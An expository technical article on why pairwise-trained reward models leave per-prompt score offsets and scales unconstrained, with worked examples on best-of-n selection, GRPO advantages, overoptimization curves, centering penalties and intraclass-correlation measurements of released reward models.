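# Prompt-dependent offsets and scales in Bradley-Terry reward model scores

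## Reward models, best-of-n selection and group-based training

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, meant to reflect how good people would find the response. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in place of human ratings, because people could not read everything a language model writes during training. The most common kind of reward model is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person has picked the better response in each pair.

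Training on such pairs teaches the network how far apart the scores of two responses to the same prompt should be, but it doesn't determine the typical score for that prompt. Each prompt can therefore have its own prompt offset, an amount added equally to the scores of all its responses. In practice, prompts also differ in prompt scale, the spread of scores over responses sampled from a given language model. Someone who only wants the best of several answers to one question can ignore both. They matter when someone draws a single histogram of scores from many prompts, filters a dataset by score, or fits a mathematical model to the scores.

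### From pairs of responses to scores

A reward model usually starts as a language model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of RLHF to summaries of Reddit posts, started with a model that could already summarize and added a randomly initialized linear layer that outputs a single number. In the version that is now standard, which Lambert describes in *Reward Modeling*, the network takes the prompt and response together as input, and the linear layer converts its internal state at the end of the text into the score.

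The link between scores and human choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each item i a positive strength p_i and sets the probability that a judge prefers i to j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r, with r the score, gives for two responses y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

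Equal scores mean a 50% chance for either response. A lead of 1 point means 73%, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average of

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so a pair scored 5 and 3 has the same loss as a pair scored 105 and 103. This is why the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating a reward model as an absolute measuring device.

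Collecting more comparisons per prompt does not determine the offsets between prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, had labelers rank four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four yields 6 pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, but no pair compares responses to different prompts. Before using the scores, the researchers added a constant that made human-written demonstrations average zero. This shifted the scores for every prompt by the same amount, so any differences between prompt offsets remained.

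### Best-of-n selection

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection, which samples n responses to a prompt, scores each one, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The language model does not change. Only the order of the n scores matters, so any transformation that preserves the order within a prompt also preserves the choice.

Researchers want to know how far such a procedure moves from the original model's behavior. They treat a language model as a policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to responses, and measure the distance between two policies by their KL divergence. To compute it, take a response from the new policy, divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, take the natural logarithm, and average over responses. The unit is the nat. For best-of-n the usual formula is

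KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

If responses never tie or repeat, the KL divergence between best-of-n selection and the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n. Each response can be represented by u, the fraction of the model's responses to the same prompt that score lower. For a single random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, u has density n·u^(n−1), because the maximum falls below a given level only if all n draws do. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density. This equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/n. Prompt offsets and scales don't affect the result, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

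| n | KL divergence (nats) | Square root of KL |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

The divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so optimizing hard with best-of-n takes many samples. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* mentions that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n needs about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach that divergence.

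*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the true divergence never exceeds the value given by the usual formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, and that it can be far smaller when responses repeat. In the paper's example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. For any n, the best-of-n policy can at most always return the better output, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.17 at n = 64. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely response is much less than 1. This condition often holds for long free-form answers but fails for one-word answers.

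OpenAI explains how to estimate the quality of best-of-n without repeating the whole procedure many times, by averaging over every subset of size n from one set of N scored responses to a prompt. The response ranked i-th from the bottom has the highest score in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) subsets, where C counts combinations, and that fraction is its weight. For four responses and n = 2, the weights from worst to best are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Averaging another measure of quality with the same weights estimates how good the selected responses are on that measure.

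### Group-based training

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, making high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The training algorithm compares each response's reward with a baseline, the reward expected for that prompt. The reward minus this baseline is the response's advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in the two early RLHF papers above, trains a second network to predict the expected reward.

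Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), dispenses with that network. For each prompt it samples a group of G responses from the current model, scores them, and computes

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the basic version of the method every token of response i (a token is a word or piece of a word) receives the advantage A_i. DeepSeek used groups of 64.

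Suppose four responses to a prompt have rewards of 1.3, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.7. The mean is 2.0, so the deviations are −0.7, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. Their squares sum to 1.00, so the standard deviation is √(1.00/4) = 0.5. Dividing each deviation by 0.5 gives advantages of −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. Training raises the probability of the last two responses, mostly the fourth, and lowers that of the first two, mostly the first. Adding 10 points to all four rewards would not change the advantages.

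*DeepSeekMath* presents this group-relative calculation as a good fit for reward models, which learn from comparisons between outputs on the same question. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the related point that the advantage measures only a response's value relative to its peers for that prompt, which is one reason practitioners often sample many responses per prompt. The formula also works without a reward model. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training applies the same subtraction and division to these rewards.

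### Overoptimization and analytic models of it

Best-of-n and GRPO both favor responses that the reward model scores highly, but the reward model only approximates what people want. Researchers call the score being optimized the proxy reward, and the score that stands for true quality in an experiment the gold reward. Overoptimization occurs when the gold reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports an early case in which people judged the quality of summaries. Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with human preferences.

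An analytic model of overoptimization is a formula that gives the gold reward as a function of how strongly one has optimized the proxy. A developer could use it to predict where the gold reward peaks and stop optimizing there. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) presented the best-known formulas in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. Its scores were the gold reward, and they used it to label the pairs for training proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

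With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and with the scores recentred so that the initial policy averages zero, they found

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

R is the gold reward, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and each proxy model. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β the damage that accumulates. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 147 samples per prompt. At d = 4, the gain has fallen back to zero. The second curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Its slope is infinite at zero, and Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds there.

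The researchers chose both formulas by trying candidates against data, so the curves summarize measurements rather than follow from a theory. They settled on the best-of-n formula using n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. They also caution against comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence, because reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence to achieve the same effect.

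Other analytic models assume particular distributions for scores and errors, often normal ones. In the simplest, which Gao and colleagues also discuss, the proxy reward is the sum of a normally distributed gold reward and an independent, normally distributed error. The expected gold reward then rises by Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error)) for every point of proxy reward, or by half a point if the two variances are equal. Under these assumptions the expected gold reward never falls as the proxy reward rises, but the measured curves do fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, for which its scores stop tracking quality.

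*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) presents a more recent model that adds the amount of training data. The model draws the gold reward of every possible response independently from one normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The paper proves that the expected gain is then at most σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Further optimization therefore stops raising the bound once K passes roughly the logarithm of the amount of data. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the best gold reward achieved grew about as the square root of log M, as the bound suggests. The theory uses the same mean and σ for every prompt, so it excludes prompt offsets and scales.

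The choice of score distribution can change the answer qualitatively. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) examines heavy-tailed proxy rewards, meaning the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. In its experiments, when a KL penalty was the only restraint, the gold reward first rose and then collapsed. Anyone building a model of this kind has to choose a distribution for the scores, and the obvious way to choose one is to plot them.

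### Two prompts in one histogram

Suppose a reward model scores nine responses to prompt A and nine to prompt B. The scores for A are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the scores for B are the same numbers plus 6.

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Responses to B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
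| Pooled | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The two prompts' scores have the same order and the same gaps, so best-of-n selects the corresponding response for each prompt, GRPO computes the same nine advantages, and the Bradley-Terry model gives the same probability for each corresponding pair. Each prompt's scores have a symmetric distribution with one peak and a standard deviation of 1.15.

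The pooled scores have two peaks and a standard deviation of 3.21, nearly three times as large. Their mean is 5, a score that no response received. Someone who saw only the bottom row might conclude that the language model writes two kinds of response, good and bad, or that a normal distribution describes the scores poorly. Both conclusions would come from the 6-point difference between the prompts, which the training loss does not constrain.

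A smaller offset is harder to notice. If B's scores exceed A's by 2 instead of 6, the pooled counts for scores 0 to 6 are 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 2 and 1. They form a single flat-topped hump with a standard deviation of 1.53 and no visible sign of a mixture. A model fitted to these counts would overstate the spread within each prompt by about a third.

The same offsets affect decisions that pool responses. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) study filtering training data by keeping the highest-scoring fraction of responses across many prompts. They point out that adding a prompt-dependent constant does not change comparisons within a prompt, but raises or lowers all of that prompt's scores relative to those of other prompts. In the example with the 6-point offset, keeping the top half of the pool retains all nine responses to B and discards every response to A, even the best. That selection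 would be right if the responses to B really were better, but the scores alone are not enough to determine whether they were.

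## What pairwise training fixes and what it leaves free

### Why the loss cannot determine prompt offsets

Take any reward model r and any function c that depends only on the prompt, and define r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt,

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The Bradley-Terry loss depends on the scores only through this difference, so every training pair has the same loss under r′ as under r. Pairwise accuracy (the share of pairs in which the preferred response scores higher) and the ranking of each prompt's responses depend only on the sign of the difference, so they stay the same too. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note that a suitable c can set the fraction of pooled variance that lies between prompts to any value from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Two reward models with identical losses can therefore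 have very different pooled score histograms.

In classical uses of the Bradley-Terry model, such as ranking sports teams, only one constant is free. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) removes it by making all the scores sum to zero. One constraint is enough when a chain of comparisons links every item to every other. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that scores that exactly reproduce the choice probabilities are then unique up to one added constant. Comparisons for a reward model normally stay within a prompt, so a dataset with 10,000 prompts has at least 10,000 unlinked groups, each with its own free constant. If annotators compare four responses to a prompt as two separate pairs, that prompt has two free constants.

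Comparing responses to different prompts would link the groups, because the offset c(x) would no longer cancel. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues for such comparisons, but to train more accurate models rather than to determine the offsets.

The free constants cause trouble when someone combines several reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the median or minimum of several models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own c(x). Suppose model 1 gives responses A and B scores of 1 and 0, and model 2 gives them 10 and 12. The minimum is 1 for A and 0 for B, so A wins and model 2 has no influence. Subtracting each model's average for the prompt gives 0.5 and −0.5 for model 1, and −1 and 1 for model 2. The minimum is now −1 for A and −0.5 for B, so B wins.

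### Regression on ratings

Some datasets contain ratings of individual responses, and a reward model can learn to predict the rating h(x, y) by minimizing the squared error. This loss does depend on c(x). Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split it into two terms for the n responses to a prompt. With e_j = r_j − h_j for the error on response j, and ē for the average error,

mean squared error = (1/n) Σ (e_j − ē)² + ē².

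The first term measures errors in the differences between responses, and c(x) cancels out of it. The second term is ē², the squared difference between the prompt's mean score and its mean rating. Adding c(x) turns it into (ē + c(x))², which is smallest at c(x) = −ē, so training moves each prompt's mean score toward its mean rating.

Suppose two responses have ratings of 4 and 2, and the model scores them 7 and 5. The Bradley-Terry loss is the same as for scores of 4 and 2, but the mean squared error is 9 instead of 0.

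### Label noise and the size of score gaps

Multiplying the scores by a constant changes the gaps between them, so pairwise labels can determine scale in a way that they cannot determine offsets. Suppose a fraction q of annotators prefers y₁ to y₂, and let Δ be the score gap r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). The average loss on this pair is

−q log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) log σ(−Δ).

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to the score gap Δ is σ(Δ) − q, where q is the fraction of annotators who prefer the first response. It is zero at Δ = log(q / (1 − q)), the log-odds of the choice. If 73% of annotators agree, the best gap is about 1, and if 88% agree, it is about 2. A wider gap would add more loss on the minority's labels than it would remove on the majority's.

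Scores are therefore measured in units of annotator noise. This assumes, as Sun and colleagues explain, that each annotator judges a response by its true quality plus a personal bias, and that the difference between two biases follows the same standard logistic distribution for every prompt and every pair. If the biases are T times as large, the probability of preferring y₁ becomes σ(D/T), where D is the difference in true quality, so the fitted score gap shrinks from D to D/T. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example with simulated labels, in which doubling T lowers the rate of correct labels for a pair from 90% to 75%. The corresponding score gaps are 2.20 and 1.10.

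Prompts can therefore have different scales even when their responses vary equally in quality. Suppose annotators judging answers to a coding question have T = 1, and annotators judging poems have T = 2. A reward model that fits both sets of labels exactly will give the coding answers scores with twice the standard deviation of the poems' scores. The labels would be the same if both groups had T = 2 and the coding answers varied twice as much in quality as the poems.

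Xing formalizes this ambiguity by modeling the log-odds of a choice as η + βD. Here D is the difference in quality between the two responses, β measures how strongly the annotator's attention transmits that difference, and η is a default tendency, such as favoring the first answer shown. The labels determine only the sum, so a small gap in fitted scores can mean that two responses are nearly equal or that annotators rarely notice an important difference between them. When β is the same for all pairs within a prompt and η is zero, the fitted scores are β times the true quality plus a constant, so β acts as a prompt-specific scale.

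When β varies between pairs within a prompt, the fitted scores can rank responses in the wrong order. Xing's example has three responses A, B and C with true quality 2, 1 and 0. For a small ε, the log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C, and 5ε for B over C. A majority prefers the better response in every pair, but the best Bradley-Terry fit ranks B above A, with scores of 2.67ε for A, 3.33ε for B and 0 for C. Standardizing the scores within the prompt would not help, because it preserves their order.

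Evidence on how much β varies is indirect. Xing reanalyzed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The slope linking the true difference to the log-odds of a choice ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across people, a factor of six. Judging angles is very different from judging essays, and these differences are between people rather than prompts, but they would affect prompt scales if different people labeled different prompts.

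### Labels that a model can fit perfectly

The calculation above assumes that annotators disagree. If y₁ always wins, the loss is −log σ(Δ), which keeps falling as Δ grows and has no minimum. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) lists losses of 0.3133 at a gap of 1 and 0.0486 at a gap of 3, and at a gap of 10 the loss is about 0.00005. Once a model orders every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the loss on every pair.

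The scale then depends on when training stops and how the scores are regularized. In the simplest case, the score gap Δ is itself the parameter being trained. Gradient descent widens it at a rate proportional to σ(−Δ), which is about e^(−Δ) for large gaps, so the gap grows like the logarithm of training time. Each tenfold increase in training time adds about 2.3 points. Adding a penalty of (λ/2)Δ² to the loss creates a minimum where σ(−Δ) = λΔ, at a gap of about 3.4 for λ = 0.01 and 5.2 for λ = 0.001. The exact figures are specific to this toy calculation, but a network that fits all its labels should show the same dependence on training length and regularization.

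Real training usually falls between the two cases. Many pairs have only one label, so a network with enough capacity and enough passes through the data can fit them all. A network that sees each pair once has to rely on similar pairs, whose labels often conflict. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) observe in *ResponseRank* that a binary choice gives the direction of a preference but not its strength, so standard training can learn strength only by generalizing between comparisons. This generalization may not work equally well for every prompt.

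In the overoptimization experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold model always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, however small the lead, so the gaps between a proxy's scores did not reflect the gold model's confidence. After the experiments, the researchers multiplied each proxy's scores by the factor that best fitted a validation set of probabilistic labels. This corrects the proxy's overall scale but does not change the ratios between its scales on different prompts.

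### Why a trained network still has definite offsets

The loss permits any offsets, but a trained network has particular ones, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured large differences between prompts in released models. The explanation starts with the output layer, which computes r(x, y) = W·h(x, y), where the hidden state h(x, y) is the network's internal state at the end of the text and W is a list of weights that all prompts share. Hong, Lee and colleagues show in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) that each pair moves W in the direction h(x, chosen) − h(x, rejected), by an amount proportional to σ(−Δ).

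Suppose h contains just two fixed numbers, the count of correct steps in the response and the length of the prompt. Prompt length is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels from the update. Its weight stays at its random starting value and adds an arbitrary offset to each prompt's scores. Weight decay, a common regularizer that shrinks all weights, would eventually remove this weight because the pairwise loss does not counteract the shrinking. The count of correct steps differs within pairs, so training gives it a positive weight, say 0.5. If responses average six correct steps on an easy question and two on a hard one, the easy question's scores will average 2 points higher from this feature alone. This offset reflects a real difference in quality, even though no annotator compared the two questions.

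In a real network the hidden states change too. Hong and colleagues show that the loss pushes the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses in opposite directions with equal force. If those states could move independently while W stayed fixed, the sum of the pair's scores would never change. But the same weights produce every hidden state, so an update for one prompt also shifts scores for others.

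The comparisons are too few to estimate each score separately. Sun and colleagues explain that estimating separate scores for N items takes on the order of N log N comparisons, but preference datasets often compare each response only once, which gives N/2 comparisons. By contrast, Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two language models, had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models. A reward model makes up for the missing comparisons by applying one learned function to all prompts and responses.

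The cancellation in the update is a mathematical fact, and such datasets do have a shortage of comparisons. We can only guess how much of a real model's offsets comes from its random start, irrelevant features of the prompt, or learned judgments of quality. Hong and colleagues found that the length of W stayed near its initial value of 1, but W could have changed direction without changing length. A more direct test would be to train the same model several times with different random output layers and check whether the prompts keep the same offsets.

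Shared representations may also make prompt scales uneven. The size of the update to W is proportional to the distance between the two hidden states, so pairs with similar representations produce weak updates. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) found that pairs of responses to reasoning problems tend to have similar representations, and that correcting for distance raised reasoning accuracy by more than 5% on average. Prompts with such pairs might therefore end up with smaller score gaps. This too is conjecture, because the experiments measured accuracy rather than the spread of scores within each prompt.

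### Pinning the zero and the scale in training

Eisenstein and colleagues needed comparable scores for their ensembles, so in 2023 they added a penalty to the loss for each training pair:

η (r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected))², with η a small positive number.

The Bradley-Terry loss depends on the difference between the two scores and the penalty depends on their sum. If a prompt has only one pair, the penalty can therefore move the midpoint of the pair to zero without changing the gap. With K responses and every possible pair, the penalties add up to

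η [(K − 2) Σ r_i² + (Σ r_i)²].

The first part, which disappears when K = 2, pulls every score toward zero and so also reduces the prompt scale. The second part centers the prompt's scores.

*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) applies the method to a reward model for mathematical reasoning and reports well-separated scores for good and bad solutions. If every training pair contains one correct and one incorrect solution, a zero at the midpoint of their scores can naturally be read as the boundary between correct and incorrect. If the pair for one prompt contains two good essays and the pair for another contains two bad ones, zero has no such meaning, and the penalty removes the difference in score level between the prompts. *BaseReward* (2025) tested penalty weights from 0 to 0.1 for a model that scores responses about images and text, and left the penalty out of its default recipe.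 Tests that compare responses to the same prompt cannot show whether the offsets have improved.

Hong and colleagues penalize the squared mean of all the scores in a batch, the set of pairs that the network processes in one training step. Positive and negative offsets can cancel in that mean, so the penalty mostly fixes one constant for the entire model. If each batch contains B randomly drawn pairs whose midpoints have mean μ and variance V, the average penalty is μ² + V/B. With 64 pairs in a batch, the penalty acts on differences between prompts only 1/64 as strongly as on the overall mean.

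They wanted to make reward models more robust, and they say the penalty helps by restraining extreme individual scores. That explanation does not follow from the formula as they state it, because its gradient is the same for every response and proportional to the batch mean. At the highest penalty weight they tried, accuracy on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench rose from 47.8% to 55.7%, but accuracy on the easy ones fell from 88.4% to 81.9%.

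The table compares these methods on two prompts with one pair each. The human ratings are 4 and 2 for the first pair, and 2 and 0 for the second. Each penalty appears without its weight, and the pair penalty and squared error are averages.

| Scores for prompt 1 | Scores for prompt 2 | Bradley-Terry loss | Pair penalty | Batch penalty | Squared error against ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
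| 4, 2 | −2, −4 | 0.13 | 36 | 0 | 8 |
| 4, 2 | 4, 2 | 0.13 | 36 | 9 | 2 |
| 4, 2 | 2, 0 | 0.13 | 20 | 4 | 0 |

Only regression on ratings favors the last row, where prompt 1 scores higher because its responses have better ratings. A score of zero then means zero on the rating scale, so the zero point is only as consistent as people's use of that scale.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, pin both offset and scale. They observe that a Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement between annotators only by shrinking the score gap, so their model gives each response a mean r and a standard deviation s. Pairwise labels cannot determine these, since doubling every r and every s leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The researchers therefore add labels for whether a response exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If z₁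 and z₂ are the normal quantiles of the two probabilities, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

With thresholds of 0 and 2 and probabilities of 84% and 50%, z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so s and r are both about 2. The weak point is the source of the labels, because Fang and colleagues generate some of them by applying thresholds to the pooled scores of another reward model. If that model was trained on pairwise comparisons, its own prompt offsets carry over into the labels.

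Other methods use the strength of preferences. They affect the scale but leave the offset c(x) free, because they use only score differences. One loss in *HelpSteer2-Preference* is −log σ(Δ − m), where m is the annotator's rating of how much better the chosen response is. At a gap of Δ = 3, the loss for a strong preference (m = 3) is 0.69, compared with 0.05 without the margin, so training keeps widening the gap. *When Distance Distracts* found that adding margins did not consistently improve on the ordinary loss. Kaufmann and colleagues use indirect signals such as response time, because people tend to decide faster when a preference is strong. They rank comparisons by speed within groups, such as those from one annotator, and train the score gaps to follow that order. A group can include many prompts, so this should make gaps more comparable between prompts.

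### A zero set on training pairs and the mean under another policy

The mean score for a prompt depends on which policy writes the responses. Suppose the pair penalty works perfectly, so that the scores of the training responses average zero for each of two prompts, A and B. A newer language model writes much better answers to A but only slightly better answers to B, and its scores average 2.0 on A and 0.3 on B. Its pooled scores again include a 1.7-point difference between the prompts.

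Even with an unchanged policy, the midpoint of one pair's scores is a poor estimate of the prompt's mean. If the two responses are independent samples and the prompt scale is 1.15, the midpoint has a standard deviation of 1.15/√2, or 0.81, around that mean. Selecting pairs by some other criterion, such as a large difference in quality, can add a systematic error.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much the choice of policy matters when centering scores after training. They subtracted each prompt's mean score over a set of reference responses, kept the top 30% of a separate pool, and averaged the human helpfulness ratings (0 to 4) of the responses they kept. Using six references from a Qwen model, instead of twelve split between Qwen and Llama models, lowered the average rating by 0.026 to 0.092 points, depending on the reward model. With six Llama references, the change ranged from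 −0.035 to +0.044. Anyone who wants zero to mean "average for this prompt" therefore has to specify a policy and estimate the average from its responses.

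## Measuring the variation between prompts and testing whether it means anything

Scoring a sample of responses from one policy gives an average score for each prompt. The between-prompt share S is the fraction of the spread in the pooled scores that comes from differences between these averages. If S is near 1, the shape of a pooled histogram depends mostly on which prompts were included. If S is near 0, all the prompts have almost the same average. S can't show whether the prompts with high averages received better responses, because that requires information from outside the scores, such as human ratings.

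### The variance split

Choose n prompts, sample k responses to each from one policy at fixed sampling settings, and score them all with the same reward model. The usual statistical model treats each score as a sum,

r_ij = μ + a_i + e_ij,

where μ is the overall mean, a_i is the deviation of prompt i's mean from it, and e_ij is the deviation of response j from the prompt's mean. If a_i has variance σ_b² and e_ij has variance σ_w², then

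S = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

Statisticians call this ratio the intraclass correlation. Medical researchers use it to check whether repeated measurements tell patients apart, and Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain the standard way to estimate it. With r̄_i for the mean of prompt i's scores and r̄ for the mean of all the scores, calculate

MSB = k Σ (r̄_i − r̄)² / (n − 1)

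MSW = Σ Σ (r_ij − r̄_i)² / (n(k − 1)).

Over many repetitions of the experiment, MSW averages σ_w² and MSB averages kσ_b² + σ_w². The difference (MSB − MSW)/k therefore estimates σ_b², and

S = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1)MSW).

Take three prompts with four responses each.

| Prompt | Scores | Mean | Squared deviations from the prompt's mean, summed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2, 3, 4, 3 | 3 | 2 |
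| C | 0, 1, 2, 1 | 1 | 2 |

The overall mean is 2, so MSB = 4 × (0 + 1 + 1)/2 = 4. The squared deviations within prompts sum to 6, so MSW = 6/9 = 0.67. This gives S = (4 − 0.67)/(4 + 3 × 0.67) = 0.56. The estimated variance is 0.83 between prompts and 0.67 within them.

The variance of the three prompt means is 1.00, which overstates σ_b² if used in place of the estimate from the mean squares. Each mean comes from only four scores, so it has a sampling error with variance σ_w²/k, here 0.17. Using 1.00 instead of 0.83 would raise S to 0.60. The error grows with fewer responses per prompt. If the prompts did not differ at all, using the variance of the means would still give an average share of about 1/(k + 1), which is 0.33 for two responses per prompt, 0.20 for four and 0.03 for 32.

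The correct estimator can be negative, because MSB sometimes falls below MSW by chance. *Intracluster correlation coefficients for sample size calculations*, a study of medical practices, attributes negative estimates to sampling error and sets them to zero, but notes that true negative values can occur, for example when the groups compete with each other.

Three prompts are far too few to measure S. If the scores in the example are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for S runs from 0.01 to 0.98, and scoring more responses to the same three prompts would barely narrow it. Mondal, Vanbelle and colleagues (2024) point out in *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* that a study of this kind has to choose both the number of groups and the number of measurements per group. For S, a few responses to each of several hundred prompts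 work well.

That design measures each prompt's scale poorly. For normally distributed scores, the standard error of a variance estimate is about 82% of the true variance with four responses and 25% with 32. When prompts have different scales, MSW estimates the average of their variances, so S still summarizes the whole set fairly but doesn't describe any one prompt.

### Shares in released reward models

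Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured S for six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used two public datasets in which people rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. HelpSteer2's validation set has 519 prompts with two responses each. They also took 378 prompts with four responses each from HelpSteer's validation set. The third column below comes from a test described in the next subsection.

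| Reward model | S on HelpSteer2 | S on HelpSteer2, generic prompt | S on HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (pairs) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (pairs) | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM (pairs) | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| ArmoRM-8B (ratings) | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| URM-8B (ratings) | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B (ratings) | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
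| Human ratings | −0.01 | | 0.26 |

On HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the models' scores, but almost none of the variance in human ratings of the same responses. On HelpSteer, the researchers tested eighteen scorers, including larger reward models and language models prompted to act as judges. Differences between prompts accounted for 45% to 65% of the variance in these scorers' scores, compared with 26% for the human ratings. The responses came with the datasets rather than from a single policy, so these figures could differ for other samples.

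The gap on HelpSteer may be smaller than it looks. Only one annotator rated each response there, and random disagreement among annotators adds variance within prompts, which lowers S. After correcting for this, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put the human share between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable a single rating is. On HelpSteer2, where each rating combines three annotators, the correction leaves the human share near zero. The two datasets also differ in their responses, annotators and how the annotators worked, and the researchers could not separate the effects of these differences.

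The last three models in the table learned from ratings, which do constrain prompt offsets, yet their shares are not clearly lower. Because these models differ in many other ways, the researchers also trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on the same HelpSteer2 pairs, with five random seeds per method. On HelpSteer, regression on ratings gave shares of 0.43 to 0.48, and Bradley-Terry training gave shares of 0.56 to 0.81, depending on the seed. We would expect this kind of scatter from a loss that leaves offsets free. Some of the difference between the two methods' shares came from other training settings, because the Bradley-Terry models' average share fell from 0.71 to 0.60 when they were trained with the settings chosen for regression.

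Differences between prompts also account for a large share of the variance in scores produced without pairwise training. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 rated each HelpSteer response directly, the shares were 0.60 and 0.55. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The share was 0.74 for GPT-5's scores and 0.81 for the reference labels. If these are simple shares of the total sum of squares, correcting them for the sampling error of four-response averages would give about 0.65 and 0.75.

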